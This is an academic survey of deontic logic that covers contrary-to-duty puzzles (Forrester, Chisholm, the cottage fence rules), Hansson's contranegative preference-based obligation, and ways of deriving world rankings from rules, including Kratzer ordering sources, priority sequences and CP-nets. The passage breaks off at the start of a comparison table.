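James Forrester found an even shorter puzzle in 1984. It has three premises: Smith ought not to kill Jones; if Smith does kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently; and Smith kills Jones. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, write the second premise in SDL as "if Smith kills Jones, it is obligatory that he kills him gently". Together with the third premise, this implies that Smith ought to kill Jones gently. Killing gently entails killing, so by closure he ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the first premise.

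The derivation uses closure, and in 1991 Goble, following a suggestion of Forrester's, blamed closure for the result. Prakken and Sergot object that anyone who ought not to kill must surely be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling. That inference needs closure, at least in some restricted form.

A ranking solves the puzzle while keeping closure. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu rank worlds without the murder best, worlds with a gentle murder next, and worlds with a violent one worst. There is no murder in the best worlds overall, so Smith ought not to kill Jones. In the best worlds where he does kill Jones, he does it gently, so if he kills him, he ought to do it gently. Both obligations still hold in the world where he commits the murder.

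In Prakken and Sergot's own example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The ranking has the same shape as Forrester's, with no fence at the top, then a white fence, then a fence of any other color. The best worlds overall have no fence, and the best worlds with a fence have a white one. Here both the violation and the duty that follows from it concern lasting states, and the owner can undo the violation by taking the fence down. In *Why be Afraid of Identity?*, Parent considers writing the second rule as an unconditional duty to have either no fence or a white one. That fails because this duty already follows from the ban on fences.

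An owner who puts up a white fence has still broken the first rule and must pay any fine for doing so, so the second rule is not an exception to the first. Prakken and Sergot contrast this with a third rule, which permits a fence at a cottage by the sea, so an owner who puts one up there does not break the ban.

Systems that let one norm override another have to preserve this difference. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), for example, avoids Chisholm's contradiction by treating norms as constraints that may give way. If the ban on fences lapses once there is a fence, the violation goes unrecorded. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) adopts the test that one rule can override another only if it is possible to obey the second while the first applies. Nobody can obey the ban on fences while having a fence,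 so the color rule doesn't override it.

### What the solution costs

Factual detachment is the inference from O(B/A) and the fact A to the unconditional obligation OB. It fails in the ranking for Chisholm's puzzle. The man does not go, and given that he does not go, he ought not to tell the neighbors he is coming. Yet O(not-T) is false, because he tells them in c1, the best world overall.

OT is true because best-world semantics validates a different inference, deontic detachment, which derives OT from OH and O(T/H). If he goes in all the best worlds, then those are also the best worlds in which he goes, so he tells the neighbors in all of them. Accepting both kinds of detachment would give both OT and O(not-T), which is the original contradiction. In *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen distinguishes three schools of deontic logic, which respectively keep deontic detachment,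 factual detachment, and the rule of strengthening the antecedent.

Factual detachment has to fail here for a second reason. Best-world semantics includes the law O(A/A). If factual detachment were valid, A would imply OA, so whatever anyone did would be obligatory.

As in the letter example, strengthening the antecedent has to fail too. If "Smith ought not to kill Jones" implied "given that he kills Jones, he ought not to kill him", this would combine with the duty to kill gently into a duty to do the impossible. One might allow strengthening only when the new condition leaves the duty possible to fulfil, but van der Torre and Tan show that this still gives a contradiction:

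- Smith ought not to kill Jones, so by closure he ought not to kill him gently.
- He can avoid killing gently even if he kills, by killing violently. The restricted rule therefore applies, and given that he kills Jones, he ought not to kill him gently.
- Given that he kills Jones, he also ought to kill him gently.

They propose that one may use closure only after all the strengthening is done. That blocks the second step.

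These failures matter in practice. Suppose the man is at home and will not go. The logic yields two unconditional obligations, to go and to tell the neighbors he is coming. If he fulfils only the second, he brings about c4, the worst world. He needs to apply O(not-T/not-H), the obligation not to tell them if he does not go, but the logic has no rule for deriving from it an unconditional obligation not to tell them. Parent therefore thinks that a logic without any form of detachment has little practical use.

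Without strengthening, the logic accepts too many badly written rules. Prakken and Sergot imagine a cottage with three rules that have no exceptions: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a warning sign, and there must be no sign. Best-world semantics treats these rules as consistent, although most readers would say that a dog owner cannot satisfy both of the last two. All three rules hold if "no dog, no sign" ranks first and "dog and sign" ranks above "dog, no sign". The ban on signs then affects only the top of the ranking, and the person who wrote the rules is not alerted to the conflict.

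### Worlds that are still open

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions to such puzzles into five families, one of which relies on time. The basic idea of that family appears in Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973), which makes what we ought to do depend on the best world we can "get to" from this one.

Suppose the last bus to the neighbors' village leaves at six. At five, all four worlds are open to the man and c1 is the best, so he ought to catch the bus and tell them he is coming. By seven, he has missed the bus and has told them nothing. Only c3 and c4 are still open, and c3 is better, so he ought not to tell them. The two duties don't contradict each other because they hold at different times.

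This reply restores a weaker form of detachment, which Prakken and Sergot call strong factual detachment. If O(B/A) holds and A is settled, meaning true in every world still open, then OB follows, because the best A-worlds are then the best open worlds.

Loewer and Belzer build a system on this basis. They rank complete histories and define what is obligatory at a given time as whatever is true in all the best histories that share the actual past up to that time. The method needs a best remaining history, and they count this need as a reason to accept the limit assumption. Because nobody knows everything that is settled, they call a fact A "ethically sufficient" for B if, once A is settled and B is still possible, no further fact affects whether B is obligatory or forbidden. Whether a fact is ethically sufficient is a question of value. If A is settled and ethically sufficient for B, and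 B is still possible, then O(B/A) implies a present duty to do B.

On this reply, the original duty disappears. At seven o'clock the man stays at home in every open world, so he has no obligation to help, and staying at home is obligatory. Loewer and Belzer mention a disturbing consequence of the same kind: since it is settled that Hitler murdered millions of Jews, it now ought to be that he did. They answer that this kind of "ought" is only for deliberation, and that judging what someone did requires a second operator, evaluated at an earlier time when the alternatives were open.

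José Carmo and Andrew Jones are not satisfied with replies of this kind, because they think it must be possible to violate a genuine obligation. Parent answers that "ought" suggests in conversation, but does not logically imply, that one could do otherwise. This answer explains why such sentences sound odd, but it doesn't restore the duty to help.

A more serious difficulty is that the reply does not help when the violation and the secondary duty are simultaneous. Until Smith kills Jones, he can still refrain, so the murder is not settled. Once it is settled, so is whether he was gentle. He therefore never has an unconditional duty to kill gently. The cottage owner can take the fence down on any day, so it is never settled that there will be a fence, and the duty to have a white one always remains conditional. Prakken and Sergot accept this result. In their view, an owner who is determined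 to keep the fence is still bound by the ban, and that determination should not count as an excuse in any logic.

### Ideal and actual obligation

The other main reply uses separate operators for ideal and actual obligation. Carmo and Jones developed the best-known system of this kind between 1997 and 2022. As Gabbay and Schlechta (2018) present it, each world has a set of potentially open worlds and a subset of actually open ones. Ideal obligations depend on the full set and actual obligations on the subset. Neither kind can require something that is already unavoidable.

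According to Prakken and Sergot, the smaller set can reflect an agent's firm decisions. If the cottage owner has decided to keep the fence, the actually open worlds are those with a fence, and the actual obligation is to have a white one. The ideal obligation to have no fence still holds, so the system can express both what to do next and what has gone wrong. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) takes a similar approach to Chisholm's puzzle. It defines a violation as a case where something ideally ought to be so, and could have been so in ideal circumstances, but is not.

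Prakken and Sergot object that the word "ideal" covers two different situations. Suppose the rules forbid dogs, forbid a warning sign if there is no dog, and require one if there is. An owner with a dog and a sign has an ideal obligation to have no sign, but does not violate it in any sense that matters, since the fine is only for the dog. By contrast, someone who has a white fence where fences are banned is violating the ban. Calling that ban merely ideal wrongly suggests that it does not apply. If the owner's decision to keep the fence determines the actual obligation, people can reduce what is actually required of them by deciding to break the rules.

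Carmo and Jones's system also has formal problems. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result in the 2022 version. Suppose a student can get an A, B, C, D or F.

- Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
- So under each of these conditions, the grade ought to be "A or C".
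- The system allows the conditions to be joined: given that the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
- An obligation in this system survives under any narrower condition that still allows one to meet it. So given that the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, which now means C.

A student who misses an A therefore ought to get a C rather than a B. The last step resembles the restricted strengthening that failed for the gentle murder. Ranking the grades avoids this conclusion, because B is the best of B, C and D. Even rational monotony would not extend the obligation to students who miss an A, because missing an A was not permitted.

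The strongest version of the 1997 system does worse, because its finite models contain either no obligations, only trivial ones, or a single forbidden world. Kjos-Hanssen proves this and checks the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Such a model cannot represent the gentle murder example, which has three worlds, because a duty not to kill would have to exclude two of them. Betterness orderings do not limit the number of levels in this way, and the grade example suggests that they are the safer basis even for someone who wants separate operators for ideal and actual duties.

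### What is permitted after a violation

Given that there is a fence, the owner may have a white one but not a green one. Unconditional permissions do not help the owner choose, because there is no fence in any of the best worlds overall, so every kind of fence is forbidden, including a white one. The man who has missed the bus is in a worse position. Everything he can still do involves not helping, which is false in c1, so all of it is forbidden. A machine agent programmed to do only what is unconditionally permitted would have no permitted option after its first irreversible violation, since even doing nothing would be forbidden.

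Letting the agent detach permissions from facts would be no better. A fence is permitted given that there is a fence, for the same reason that O(A/A) holds. If the fence's existence were enough to make this permission unconditional, putting up a fence would make it legal.

An agent that acts on permissions has to ask what is permitted given its situation, and the answer depends heavily on what it counts as part of that situation. Under Loewer and Belzer's rule, which is sensible here, an act is permitted at a time if it occurs in at least one of the best histories still open. The owner can still remove the fence, so the agent looking after the cottage should treat a world without a fence as open and conclude that the fence must be removed. "Given that there is a fence" would be the right condition, and painting the fence white the right response, only if the fence could not be removed. If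 the agent could include its own intentions in the condition, it could make a white fence permitted just by planning to keep the fence.

The answer also should not be used to assign blame. Once a violation is unavoidable, it counts as permitted under this rule, because it occurs in every remaining history. An agent that must report violations or pay fines therefore needs a separate record of what was obligatory before the violation became unavoidable.

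Finally, what an agent ought to do after breaking a rule depends on how the ranking orders the worse worlds. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that once Smith has killed violently, and so broken even the fallback rule, all the remaining worlds are equally bad. Under that ranking, he may do anything next, including killing someone else. Prakken and Sergot describe a milder case, in which you ought to visit a neighbor's birthday party and later pay your taxes. If you miss the party, the best futures are no longer possible, and best-world semantics does not guarantee that you pay your taxes in the best of those that remain. Whoever builds the ranking must place the futures where you pay above those where you do not, or missing the party will make it permissible not to pay.

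## Ranking actions directly, so that whatever is better than a permitted act is permitted

To avoid closure under consequence, Sven Ove Hansson ranks by betterness the same things that O and P apply to, namely sentences about what someone does. The ranking includes "you mail the letter", "you do not mail it" and "you mail it or burn it". For short, he calls all of these "actions", even the omissions and disjunctions.

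The proposal covers one moral appraisal of one situation. It leaves aside general rules and duties that would hold in other circumstances, because he thinks a logic should get the simplest norms right first.

The approach in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues) requires only that a norm word and a value word can apply to roughly the same actions, even if they differ in meaning. The chapter grants the objection that no ranking could tell us what "ought" means, because norms guide action in a way that values do not.

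### Why obligation does not rise with value

If a meal is good, any better meal is good too. Hansson calls a predicate *positive* if, whenever it applies to something, it also applies to everything at least as good. "Good", "best" and "acceptable" are positive. "Bad" and "worst" are *negative*, because whenever they apply to something, they also apply to everything at least as bad.

The obvious way to fit "ought" into a ranking is to make it positive, so that whatever is better than an act that ought to be done also ought to be done. "Must", "ought" and "should" could then have different thresholds, which would explain why they differ in strictness. Some philosophers have held views that imply that "ought" is positive. G. E. Moore, for instance, equated being morally bound to do something with its producing the greatest possible good.

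Hansson rejects the idea that any act at least as good as an obligatory one is also obligatory, because of two kinds of example. The first involves going beyond the call of duty. If you have borrowed a car, you ought to return it on time. It would be better still to also wash it and fill the tank first, but you have no duty to do that. The second kind adds an irrelevant detail. If you ought to visit your sick aunt, visiting her and stepping into her flat left foot first is exactly as good, but you have no duty to start with your left foot.

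### Contranegativity

His alternative is to compare the failures to act. He calls O *contranegative* if it obeys this rule:

*If OA, and not-A is at least as good as not-B, then OB.*

If you ought to work hard, and being drunk at work is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk at work.

The rule does not create a duty to wash the car. It would do so only if failing to return the car washed and full were at least as bad as failing to return it at all. But returning it on time, dirty and half empty, is one way of failing to return it washed and full, and it is much less bad than not returning it. Likewise, the rule does not create a duty to visit your aunt left foot first, because one way of failing to do that is to visit her right foot first.

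Given the usual definition of P, contranegativity is equivalent to the principle that whatever is at least as good as something permitted is itself permitted. The proof is short in both directions:

- Suppose O is contranegative, A is permitted, and B is at least as good as A. If B were not permitted, not-B would be obligatory. To fail at not-B is to do B, and to fail at not-A is to do A, so contranegativity would make not-A obligatory too. Then A would not be permitted.
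- Suppose permission is positive, A is obligatory, and not-A is at least as good as not-B. If B were not obligatory, not-B would be permitted. Then not-A would be permitted as well, and A would not be obligatory.

By similar reasoning, any act at least as bad as a forbidden act is also forbidden. *Preference-Based Deontic Logic (PDL)* (Hansson 1990) started from this version of the principle.

If the ordering is transitive and total and has only finitely many levels, any contranegative O that makes something obligatory amounts to a line across the ranking. Everything above the line is permitted, everything else is forbidden, and A is obligatory if not-A falls on or below the line. A lower line gives a more lenient "ought", so one ranking can define several "oughts" of different strictness.

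Leniency matters when someone cannot do everything they ought to do. In the chapter for Gabbay and colleagues, Hansson imagines a spendthrift who has no money and whose debt is due today. A moralist keeps repeating that the debt should be paid. The moralist may be right by a strict standard, but the spendthrift is asking what to do now. A lower threshold for what is permitted could require the spendthrift to pay the creditors as much as possible without losing the means of subsistence.

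One must still decide where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden actions. One could forbid exactly what is bad, but people sometimes have a right to do slightly bad things, such as lingering in a restaurant while others wait for a table. One could also choose the strictest line that leads to no inconsistent demands, or pick an action to mark the limit.

Hansson considers a possible counterexample to contranegativity. Karen gives to Oxfam every month and also owes money to a rich relative. The consequences are worse if she stops giving than if she doesn't repay the loan, yet she may have a duty to repay and no duty to give. Hansson answers that one must compare the actions, not their consequences, and that not repaying is the worse action. This saves the principle but makes the ranking less informative. If not repaying is worse because it breaks a promise, whoever draws up the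 ranking must already know which promises are binding.

### Which laws depend on which properties

Since only contranegativity now ties O to the ranking, one can ask which property the ranking must have for each deontic law to hold. In his 2002 talk, Hansson proved seven correspondences for transitive and total orderings. Such an ordering has the property on the left if and only if every contranegative O obeys the law on the right, that is, if the law holds wherever one draws the line between permitted and forbidden actions. "A ≥ B" means "A is at least as good as B".

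| Property of the ordering, for all A and B | Deontic law |
|---|---|
| A ≥ (A or B), or B ≥ (A or B) | *Agglomeration*: OA and OB imply O(A and B) |
| (A or B) ≥ A, or (A or B) ≥ B | *Disjunctive division*: O(A and B) implies OA or OB |
| A ≥ (A and B), or A ≥ (A and not-B) | *Permissive cancellation*: P(A and B) and P(A and not-B) imply PA |
| If B implies A, then A ≥ B | *Closure*: if A implies B, then OA implies OB |
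| A ≥ (A and B), or B ≥ (A and B) | *Disjunctive closure*: OA and OB imply O(A or B) |
| A ≥ B, or (not-A and B) ≥ B | *Deontic detachment*: OA and O(A → B) imply OB |
| A ≥ (A and not-A) | OA implies O(A or not-A) |

The first row illustrates the proofs. Suppose the ordering has the property, and A and B are both obligatory. The negation of "A and B" is "not-A or not-B". The property implies that this is either no better than not-A or no better than not-B. Contranegativity makes "A and B" obligatory in either case.

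For the other direction, suppose the property fails, so that some disjunction "A or B" is strictly better than both A and B. Suppose also that an act is permitted exactly when it is strictly better than the better of A and B. Then A and B are both forbidden, so not-A and not-B are each obligatory. But "A or B" is permitted, so its negation, "not-A and not-B", is not obligatory, and agglomeration fails.

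Hansson finds the first three laws plausible. The first two properties together require the value of a disjunction to lie between the values of its parts or equal one of them. The second property implies the third. Disjunctive division is a weakened form of closure. If you ought to take the boat and rescue the swimmer, then at least one of the two is a duty by itself, but taking the boat need not be.

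Closure requires the much less natural assumption that a vaguer description is never worse than a more specific one. For example, "you steal" would have to be at least as good as "you steal to save your child from starving". Anyone who ranks the second higher can permit it without permitting the first, which breaks closure. Ross's inference from "mail it" to "mail it or burn it" is an instance of closure, so it is then no longer guaranteed.

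He has counterexamples to the remaining laws. You ought to feed your older child and you ought to feed your younger child, but you hardly have a third duty to feed one or the other. His counterexample to deontic detachment, which is axiom K of SDL, is a conference that you must attend and must not attend unannounced. If you are not going to come, you should not announce that you are, so he denies that you have a plain duty to announce that you are coming. The same use of K produced one half of the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle. He points out, against the last law, that a duty to pay your debts does not create a duty to either commit mass murder or not commit it.

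Hansson had not always rejected all of these. He derived disjunctive closure as a theorem in the 1990 system, where comparisons depend on what else the person does.

Axiom D, which says that an action and its negation can't both be obligatory, has no row because no ordering that compares some action with its own negation can guarantee it. If A is at least as good as not-A, and the cutoff is set so that A and everything ranked no higher are forbidden, then A and not-A are both forbidden, so both are obligatory. Whether the duties are consistent therefore depends on where the cutoff is set.

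The two plausible laws, agglomeration and disjunctive division, are enough to characterize a whole system. In the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues, Hansson considers finite families of "oughts" that differ only in strictness, where each ought obeys both laws and leaves at least one thing non-obligatory. These are exactly the families produced by taking a transitive ranking with finitely many levels, in which disjunctions lie between their parts, and drawing every possible line across it except one that would make everything obligatory.

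### Valuing an action by its best and worst outcomes

So far the ranking of actions has been taken as given, but adding detail can reverse it. In one of Hansson's dialogues, a tea-drinker prefers tea to coffee, but prefers coffee if there is a sweet dessert, and tea again if tea also came with the main course. Only comparisons between complete alternatives cannot be reversed this way, because there is no detail left to add. In *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001), Hansson therefore values complete alternatives first and derives the value of a sentence from the alternatives in which it is true.

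A natural way to do this is to average the values of the alternatives, weighting each by its probability. Hansson objects that the probability that you will keep some extra income should not influence your choice between keeping it and giving it away. He also objects that the average for a disjunction can fall outside the range of the averages for its parts. Suppose you can do only A (worth 6), only B (worth 6), or both (worth 0), and all three alternatives have equal weight. Then A and B each average 3, but "A or B" averages 4, which violates the property that agglomeration needs.

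He uses the best and worst cases instead, and his 2002 talk compares six methods of doing so. Each has a representation theorem, a proof that the contranegative "oughts" the method yields are exactly those that obey a certain list of laws. The theorems assume finitely many non-equivalent sentences and make special provisions for tautologies and contradictions.

| Ranking | When A is at least as good as B | Notable laws |
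|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A's worst case is at least as good | Whatever implies an obligatory act is obligatory, and so is a contradiction |
| Maximax | A's best case is at least as good | Agglomeration, closure and consistency |
| Interval maximin | Compare worst cases, and let best cases break ties | Agglomeration and division, but a contradiction is obligatory |
| Interval maximax | Compare best cases, and let worst cases break ties | Agglomeration, division, consistency and a law about chains |
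| Doubly maximizing | A is at least as good in both its best and its worst case | Agglomeration, division, consistency and a weak form of closure |
| Weighted | A has at least as high a weighted mean of best and worst | Agglomeration, division and two long conditions |

Maximax, which judges each action by its best case alone, yields standard deontic logic (SDL). A less specific description of an action can only add cases, and adding cases never makes the best one worse, so the ranking has the property that closure needs. If anything is obligatory, closure makes every tautology obligatory, and agglomeration and consistency give the rest of SDL. Ranking actions instead of worlds therefore does not avoid Ross's paradox under maximax.

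Maximin has the opposite fault. The worst case of a tautology is the worst possible outcome, so nothing ranks below a tautology. If anything is forbidden, the tautology is forbidden too, and its negation, a contradiction, becomes obligatory. Maximin is also extremely cautious. It ranks a worthless piece of paper no lower than one of two tickets in a lottery with a prize of a million. Interval maximin avoids this by taking the prize into account when the worst cases are equal, but it still makes a contradiction obligatory.

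The other three rankings have none of these faults, but their extra laws are hard to read as principles about duty. The law about chains, for interval maximax, concerns four sentences, each of which implies the next. If the first and third are obligatory but the second is not, then the fourth is obligatory too. The doubly maximizing ranking has the simplest extra law. If A implies B, B implies C, and both A and C are obligatory, then so is B. But this ranking is not total, because it leaves two actions unranked when one has the better best case and the other has the better worst case.

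In a 2002 talk, published in a journal in 2004, Hansson concluded that he had made some progress but still lacked a plausible semantics as simple as that of SDL. He is somewhat more satisfied in his later chapter for Gabbay and colleagues. There he calls the doubly maximizing version possibly the most plausible, and he considers a direct ranking of sentences a credible basis even if it isn't derived from anything more basic. He leaves open whether any way of deriving a ranking of sentences from complete alternatives yields only the simple laws.

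### The letter in numbers

The weighted ranking is easy to compute. Suppose you can do only one of three things: mail the letter, which is worth 10, leave it where it is, worth 4, or burn it, worth −20. Let the value of a sentence be the mean of the values of its best and worst cases, and let A be obligatory if not-A is worth 0 or less. By the definition of P, A is then permitted if it is worth more than 0. The last column uses a cut-off of −6 instead of 0.

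| Sentence | Best and worst | Value | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail it | 10, 10 | 10 | obligatory, permitted | obligatory, permitted |
| Leave it | 4, 4 | 4 | obligatory, permitted | optional |
| Burn it | −20, −20 | −20 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Mail it or burn it | 10, −20 | −5 | forbidden | optional |
| Do not burn it | 10, 4 | 7 | obligatory, permitted | obligatory, permitted |
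| Do not mail it | 4, −20 | −8 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Mail, leave or burn it | 10, −20 | −5 | forbidden | permitted |

Mailing is obligatory at cut-off 0, because not mailing is worth −8. "Mail it or burn it" is not obligatory, because its negation, leaving the letter, is worth 4. The disjunction isn't permitted either, because it is worth −5. So Ross's inference fails for both obligation and permission.

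However, a cut-off of 0 is too strict. It makes both mailing the letter and leaving it obligatory, since the alternative to leaving it, "mail it or burn it", is worth −5. It also forbids the last sentence in the table, which is bound to be true. Nobody can both mail the letter and leave it, but axiom D does not rule out this conflict, because no sentence in the table is obligatory together with its negation. For this reason Hansson, in the handbook, wants the whole set of obligations to be consistent.

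Any cut-off that is at least −8 and below −5 removes both faults. At −6, the obligations are to mail the letter and not to burn it, as one would expect. Ross's conclusion, "mail it or burn it", is now permitted but still not obligatory.

### Permission to leave the letter alone

At both cut-offs, you may leave the letter where it is, even though you must mail it. Changing the numbers cannot remove this result without bringing back Ross's conclusion. By the definition of P, "you may neither mail it nor burn it" is true exactly if "you ought to mail it or burn it" is false. So anyone who rejects Ross's conclusion permits leaving the letter, even if mailing it is obligatory and not mailing it is therefore forbidden. Raising the cut-off to 4 forbids leaving the letter, but it also makes "mail it or burn it" obligatory, and leaving the letter is then both forbidden and obligatory.

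The result matters for an agent that acts only on permissions. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) have such agents in mind when they distinguish permissions that a designer specifies from those that a logic derives. Suppose a mail robot lists its complete options and looks up the status of each. It finds that mailing the letter is permitted, leaving it on the desk is permitted, and burning it is forbidden. The robot could therefore leave the letter there, despite its unconditional duty to mail it. It would find the problem only if it looked up the less specific sentence "I do not mail it", which is forbidden. This can't happen in SDL, because if leaving the letter were permitted, then not mailing it would be permitted too, by closure for permission.

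Hansson's chapter for Gabbay and colleagues gives a partial reply by distinguishing our obligations from what we have to do in order to fulfil them. "Mail it or burn it" has to come true if you are to do your duty, but it is not itself one of your duties. On this distinction, the robot should check whether an option fulfils every obligation, rather than whether P holds of it. At cut-off −6, only mailing passes this test.

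Hansson had already worked out the effect of building this stricter test into the logic in the 1990 article. He calls an "ought" *obeyable* if at least one complete option contains nothing wrong. The "ought" of the example is obeyable at cut-off −6 but not at cut-off 0, where even someone who mails the letter makes the forbidden sentence "mail it or burn it" true. He then considers an *association principle*, by which whatever occurs only together with something wrong is itself wrong. Leaving the letter occurs only together with not mailing it, so the principle forbids leaving it. The principle also restores closure, and for an obeyable "ought" it restores the whole of SDL.

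A designer can therefore leave Ross's disjunction off the list of duties and still have a robot that mails the letter. But the robot then judges complete options by the same test that SDL would supply, and that test does not use the P of Hansson's logic.

The weaker permission sometimes makes sense. Hansson describes a bank janitor whose boss tells him to fetch a box of money and deliver it to another office. The janitor knows that he will probably run off with the money once he has it. He ought to fetch and deliver it, but it is doubtful that he ought to fetch it. Suppose delivering the money is worth 10, refusing the errand 0, and stealing the money −100, with a cut-off of −10. "Not delivering" is worth −50, which is below the cut-off, so delivery is obligatory. "Not fetching" is worth 0, which is above it, so fetching is not obligatory and refusing is permitted. The numbers have the same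 pattern as in the letter example, but here the permission is reasonable because the janitor cannot count on himself to carry out the best option, whereas a robot that can reliably mail a letter has no such reason to leave it unmailed.

### Obligation as a preference between two cases

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, take up Hansson's idea and include conditional obligations. They define O(B/A) to hold if "A and B" is better than "A and not-B". Without a condition, A is obligatory if it is better than not-A, and permitted if it is at least as good as not-A. To compare two sentences, they choose for each a single world where it is true and that differs as little as possible from the actual world. They then compare the utilities of these two worlds, rather than the best and worst cases of each sentence.

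On this definition, all four sentences of Chisholm's puzzle can be true together. Unlike in best-world semantics, factual detachment is valid if closeness means that no facts change unnecessarily. In that case, the man who stays at home has an unconditional obligation not to tell his neighbors he is coming. Deontic detachment fails. O(A/A) also fails, because nothing can be better than the impossible case "A and not-A". Agglomeration, which Hansson keeps, fails too.

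The definition also produces conditional duties between unrelated acts. Tying your shoelaces and saving a rainforest is better than tying them and not saving it, so you ought to save a rainforest if you tie your shoelaces. Osherson and Weinstein reply that a logic need not represent where obligations come from.

A more serious problem is that the definition makes almost no acts optional, because an act is optional only if doing it and not doing it are exactly equally good. If returning the car washed and with a full tank is better than not doing so, it is a duty, even if it is generous. Osherson and Weinstein also endorse a principle similar to contranegativity and a form of the principle that obligation rises with value. The borrowed car is a counterexample to the principle that obligation rises with value.

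They reject Ross's inference and explicitly accept that, as a result, one can be permitted to do A and B together without being permitted to do B. They defend this with a medical case. A surgical team may anesthetize a patient and make an incision, but it does not follow that the team may make an incision, since that is forbidden if they have forgotten the anesthetic.

The case is convincing, but a team that does both things breaks no duty, whereas someone who leaves the letter breaks the duty to mail it. To see this in their own definition, suppose the letter is lying on the desk, with the same values as before. Mailing it is worth 10 and not mailing it 4, so mailing is obligatory. Ross's conclusion fails only if you burn the letter in the closest world where you mail or burn it. "Mail it or burn it" is then worth −20 and leaving the letter 4, so leaving it is also obligatory.

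## Where the ordering comes from: rules, priorities and explicit permissions

The systems described so far start from a finished ranking of possible worlds, but people who govern a town or program a robot write rules. Ranking the worlds by hand would be impractical, because twenty independent yes-or-no facts already produce over a million of them. Several methods compute a ranking from a short list of rules, and they can rank the same worlds differently.

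Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, imagine a mayor who regulates dogs and fences. Her main rules are:

- There must be no dog.
- If there is a dog, there must be a fence.
- If there is no dog, there must be no fence.

These rules have the same form as those in Chisholm's puzzle about the man who ought to help his neighbors. A house can be in four states: no dog or fence, only a fence, both a dog and a fence, or only a dog.

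### Comparing worlds by the rules they satisfy

In *Modality*, the linguist Kratzer (1991) interprets words such as "must" using an *ordering source*, a set of propositions that describe an ideal, such as the content of the law. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every proposition in the set that the other satisfies. Linglib, a software library of linguistic theories, quotes this definition with a warning against ranking worlds by how many propositions they satisfy.

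| State of the house | No dog | If a dog, a fence | If no dog, no fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | yes | yes | yes |
| Fence only | yes | yes | no |
| Dog with fence | no | yes | yes |
| Dog only | no | no | yes |

A house with neither a dog nor a fence satisfies all three rules, so it is best. A house with a dog and a fence is strictly better than one with only a dog, because it satisfies the same rule and one more. A house with only a fence is incomparable with both of the houses that have a dog.

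Best-world semantics then recovers the mayor's three rules as obligations. Oddly, though, an unfenced dog, which breaks two rules, ranks no worse than a fence without a dog, which breaks one. This is because anyone with a dog automatically satisfies "if there is no dog, there must be no fence", and the method counts this in the dog owner's favor. So if there must be exactly one of a dog or a fence, both options are maximal and the owner may choose the dog.

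Counting would put the unfenced dog last, but the count depends on how the mayor divides up her text. A house with a dog and a fence scores two, as does a house with a fence all round and no dog. If she splits the last rule into one for front fences and one for back fences, every house with a dog satisfies both, so the house with a dog and a fence now scores three while the other still scores two. Inclusion leaves these two states incomparable both before and after the split.

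For some lists of rules, counting and inclusion give the same ranking. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare uses two rules: do not park, and if you park, pay. Not parking satisfies both rules, parking and paying satisfies one, and parking without paying satisfies neither. Both methods give these three levels because anyone who obeys the ban on parking also satisfies the rule about paying.

### Priority sequences and graphs

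Van Benthem and colleagues build rankings from what they call priority sequences. A priority sequence is a finite list of conditions, each strictly weaker than the one before, so every world that satisfies one condition also satisfies all the later ones. They compare worlds by Kratzer's rule. Because the conditions are nested, the resulting ordering is total, and n conditions produce at most n + 1 levels. Forrester's puzzle becomes the sequence "no murder", then "if there is a murder, it is gentle".

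The mayor's rules do not form such a sequence, because "no dog" neither implies nor follows from "if there is no dog, there is no fence". She could write this instead:

1. There is neither a dog nor a fence.
2. There is no dog.
3. If there is a dog, there is a fence.

The ranking, from best to worst, is now neither dog nor fence, fence only, dog with fence, dog only. If she replaces the middle condition with "there is a fence exactly if there is a dog", the two middle states change places. If she deletes it, they tie. All three sequences make her original rules true, so she has to decide how a useless fence compares with a fenced dog, which those rules left open.

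In return, she can find out what is obligatory without building the ranking. Given a fact, she goes down the sequence to the first condition consistent with it, and whatever follows from the two together is obligatory. If there is a dog, the first two conditions cannot be true, and the last one requires a fence. If no condition is consistent with the fact, only what follows from the fact itself is obligatory. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that this procedure always agrees with best-world semantics.

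A priority graph drops the requirement that any two conditions be nested, so some worlds may be incomparable. But in this framework one condition can still have priority over another only if the first implies the second. A rule-maker who thinks privacy matters more than punctuality therefore cannot put "leave the letter sealed" above "mail it today". They have to write the priority as compound conditions, such as "sealed and on time", then "sealed". This quickly becomes impractical as rules are added. If the most important rule on which two worlds differ always decides between them, n independent rules give 2ⁿ levels. A sequence then needs 2ⁿ − 1 conditions, which is seven for three rules and 1,023 for ten.

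### Preferences with all else equal

Artificial intelligence researchers have a compact notation for preferences, the conditional preference network or CP-net. It has one small table for each variable, which states which value is better, all else being equal, and whether this depends on other variables. Calegari and colleagues translate each conditional obligation into a row of such a table. The mayor's rules become:

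| Variable | Situation | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | any | no dog | dog |
| Fence | there is a dog | fence | no fence |
| Fence | there is no dog | no fence | fence |

Each row compares only worlds that differ in a single variable, and the other comparisons follow by transitivity. A house with neither a dog nor a fence is better than one with only a fence (last row), which is better than one with both (first row), which is better than one with only a dog (middle row). The four states are therefore ranked in a single order from best to worst, although the mayor never said how a fence without a dog compares with a fenced dog. That comparison comes from reading "no dog" as "any house is better without its dog", even if removing the dog leaves a fence with no purpose.

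| Method | Ranking, from best to worst | Permitted if there is either a dog or a fence, but not both |
|---|---|---|
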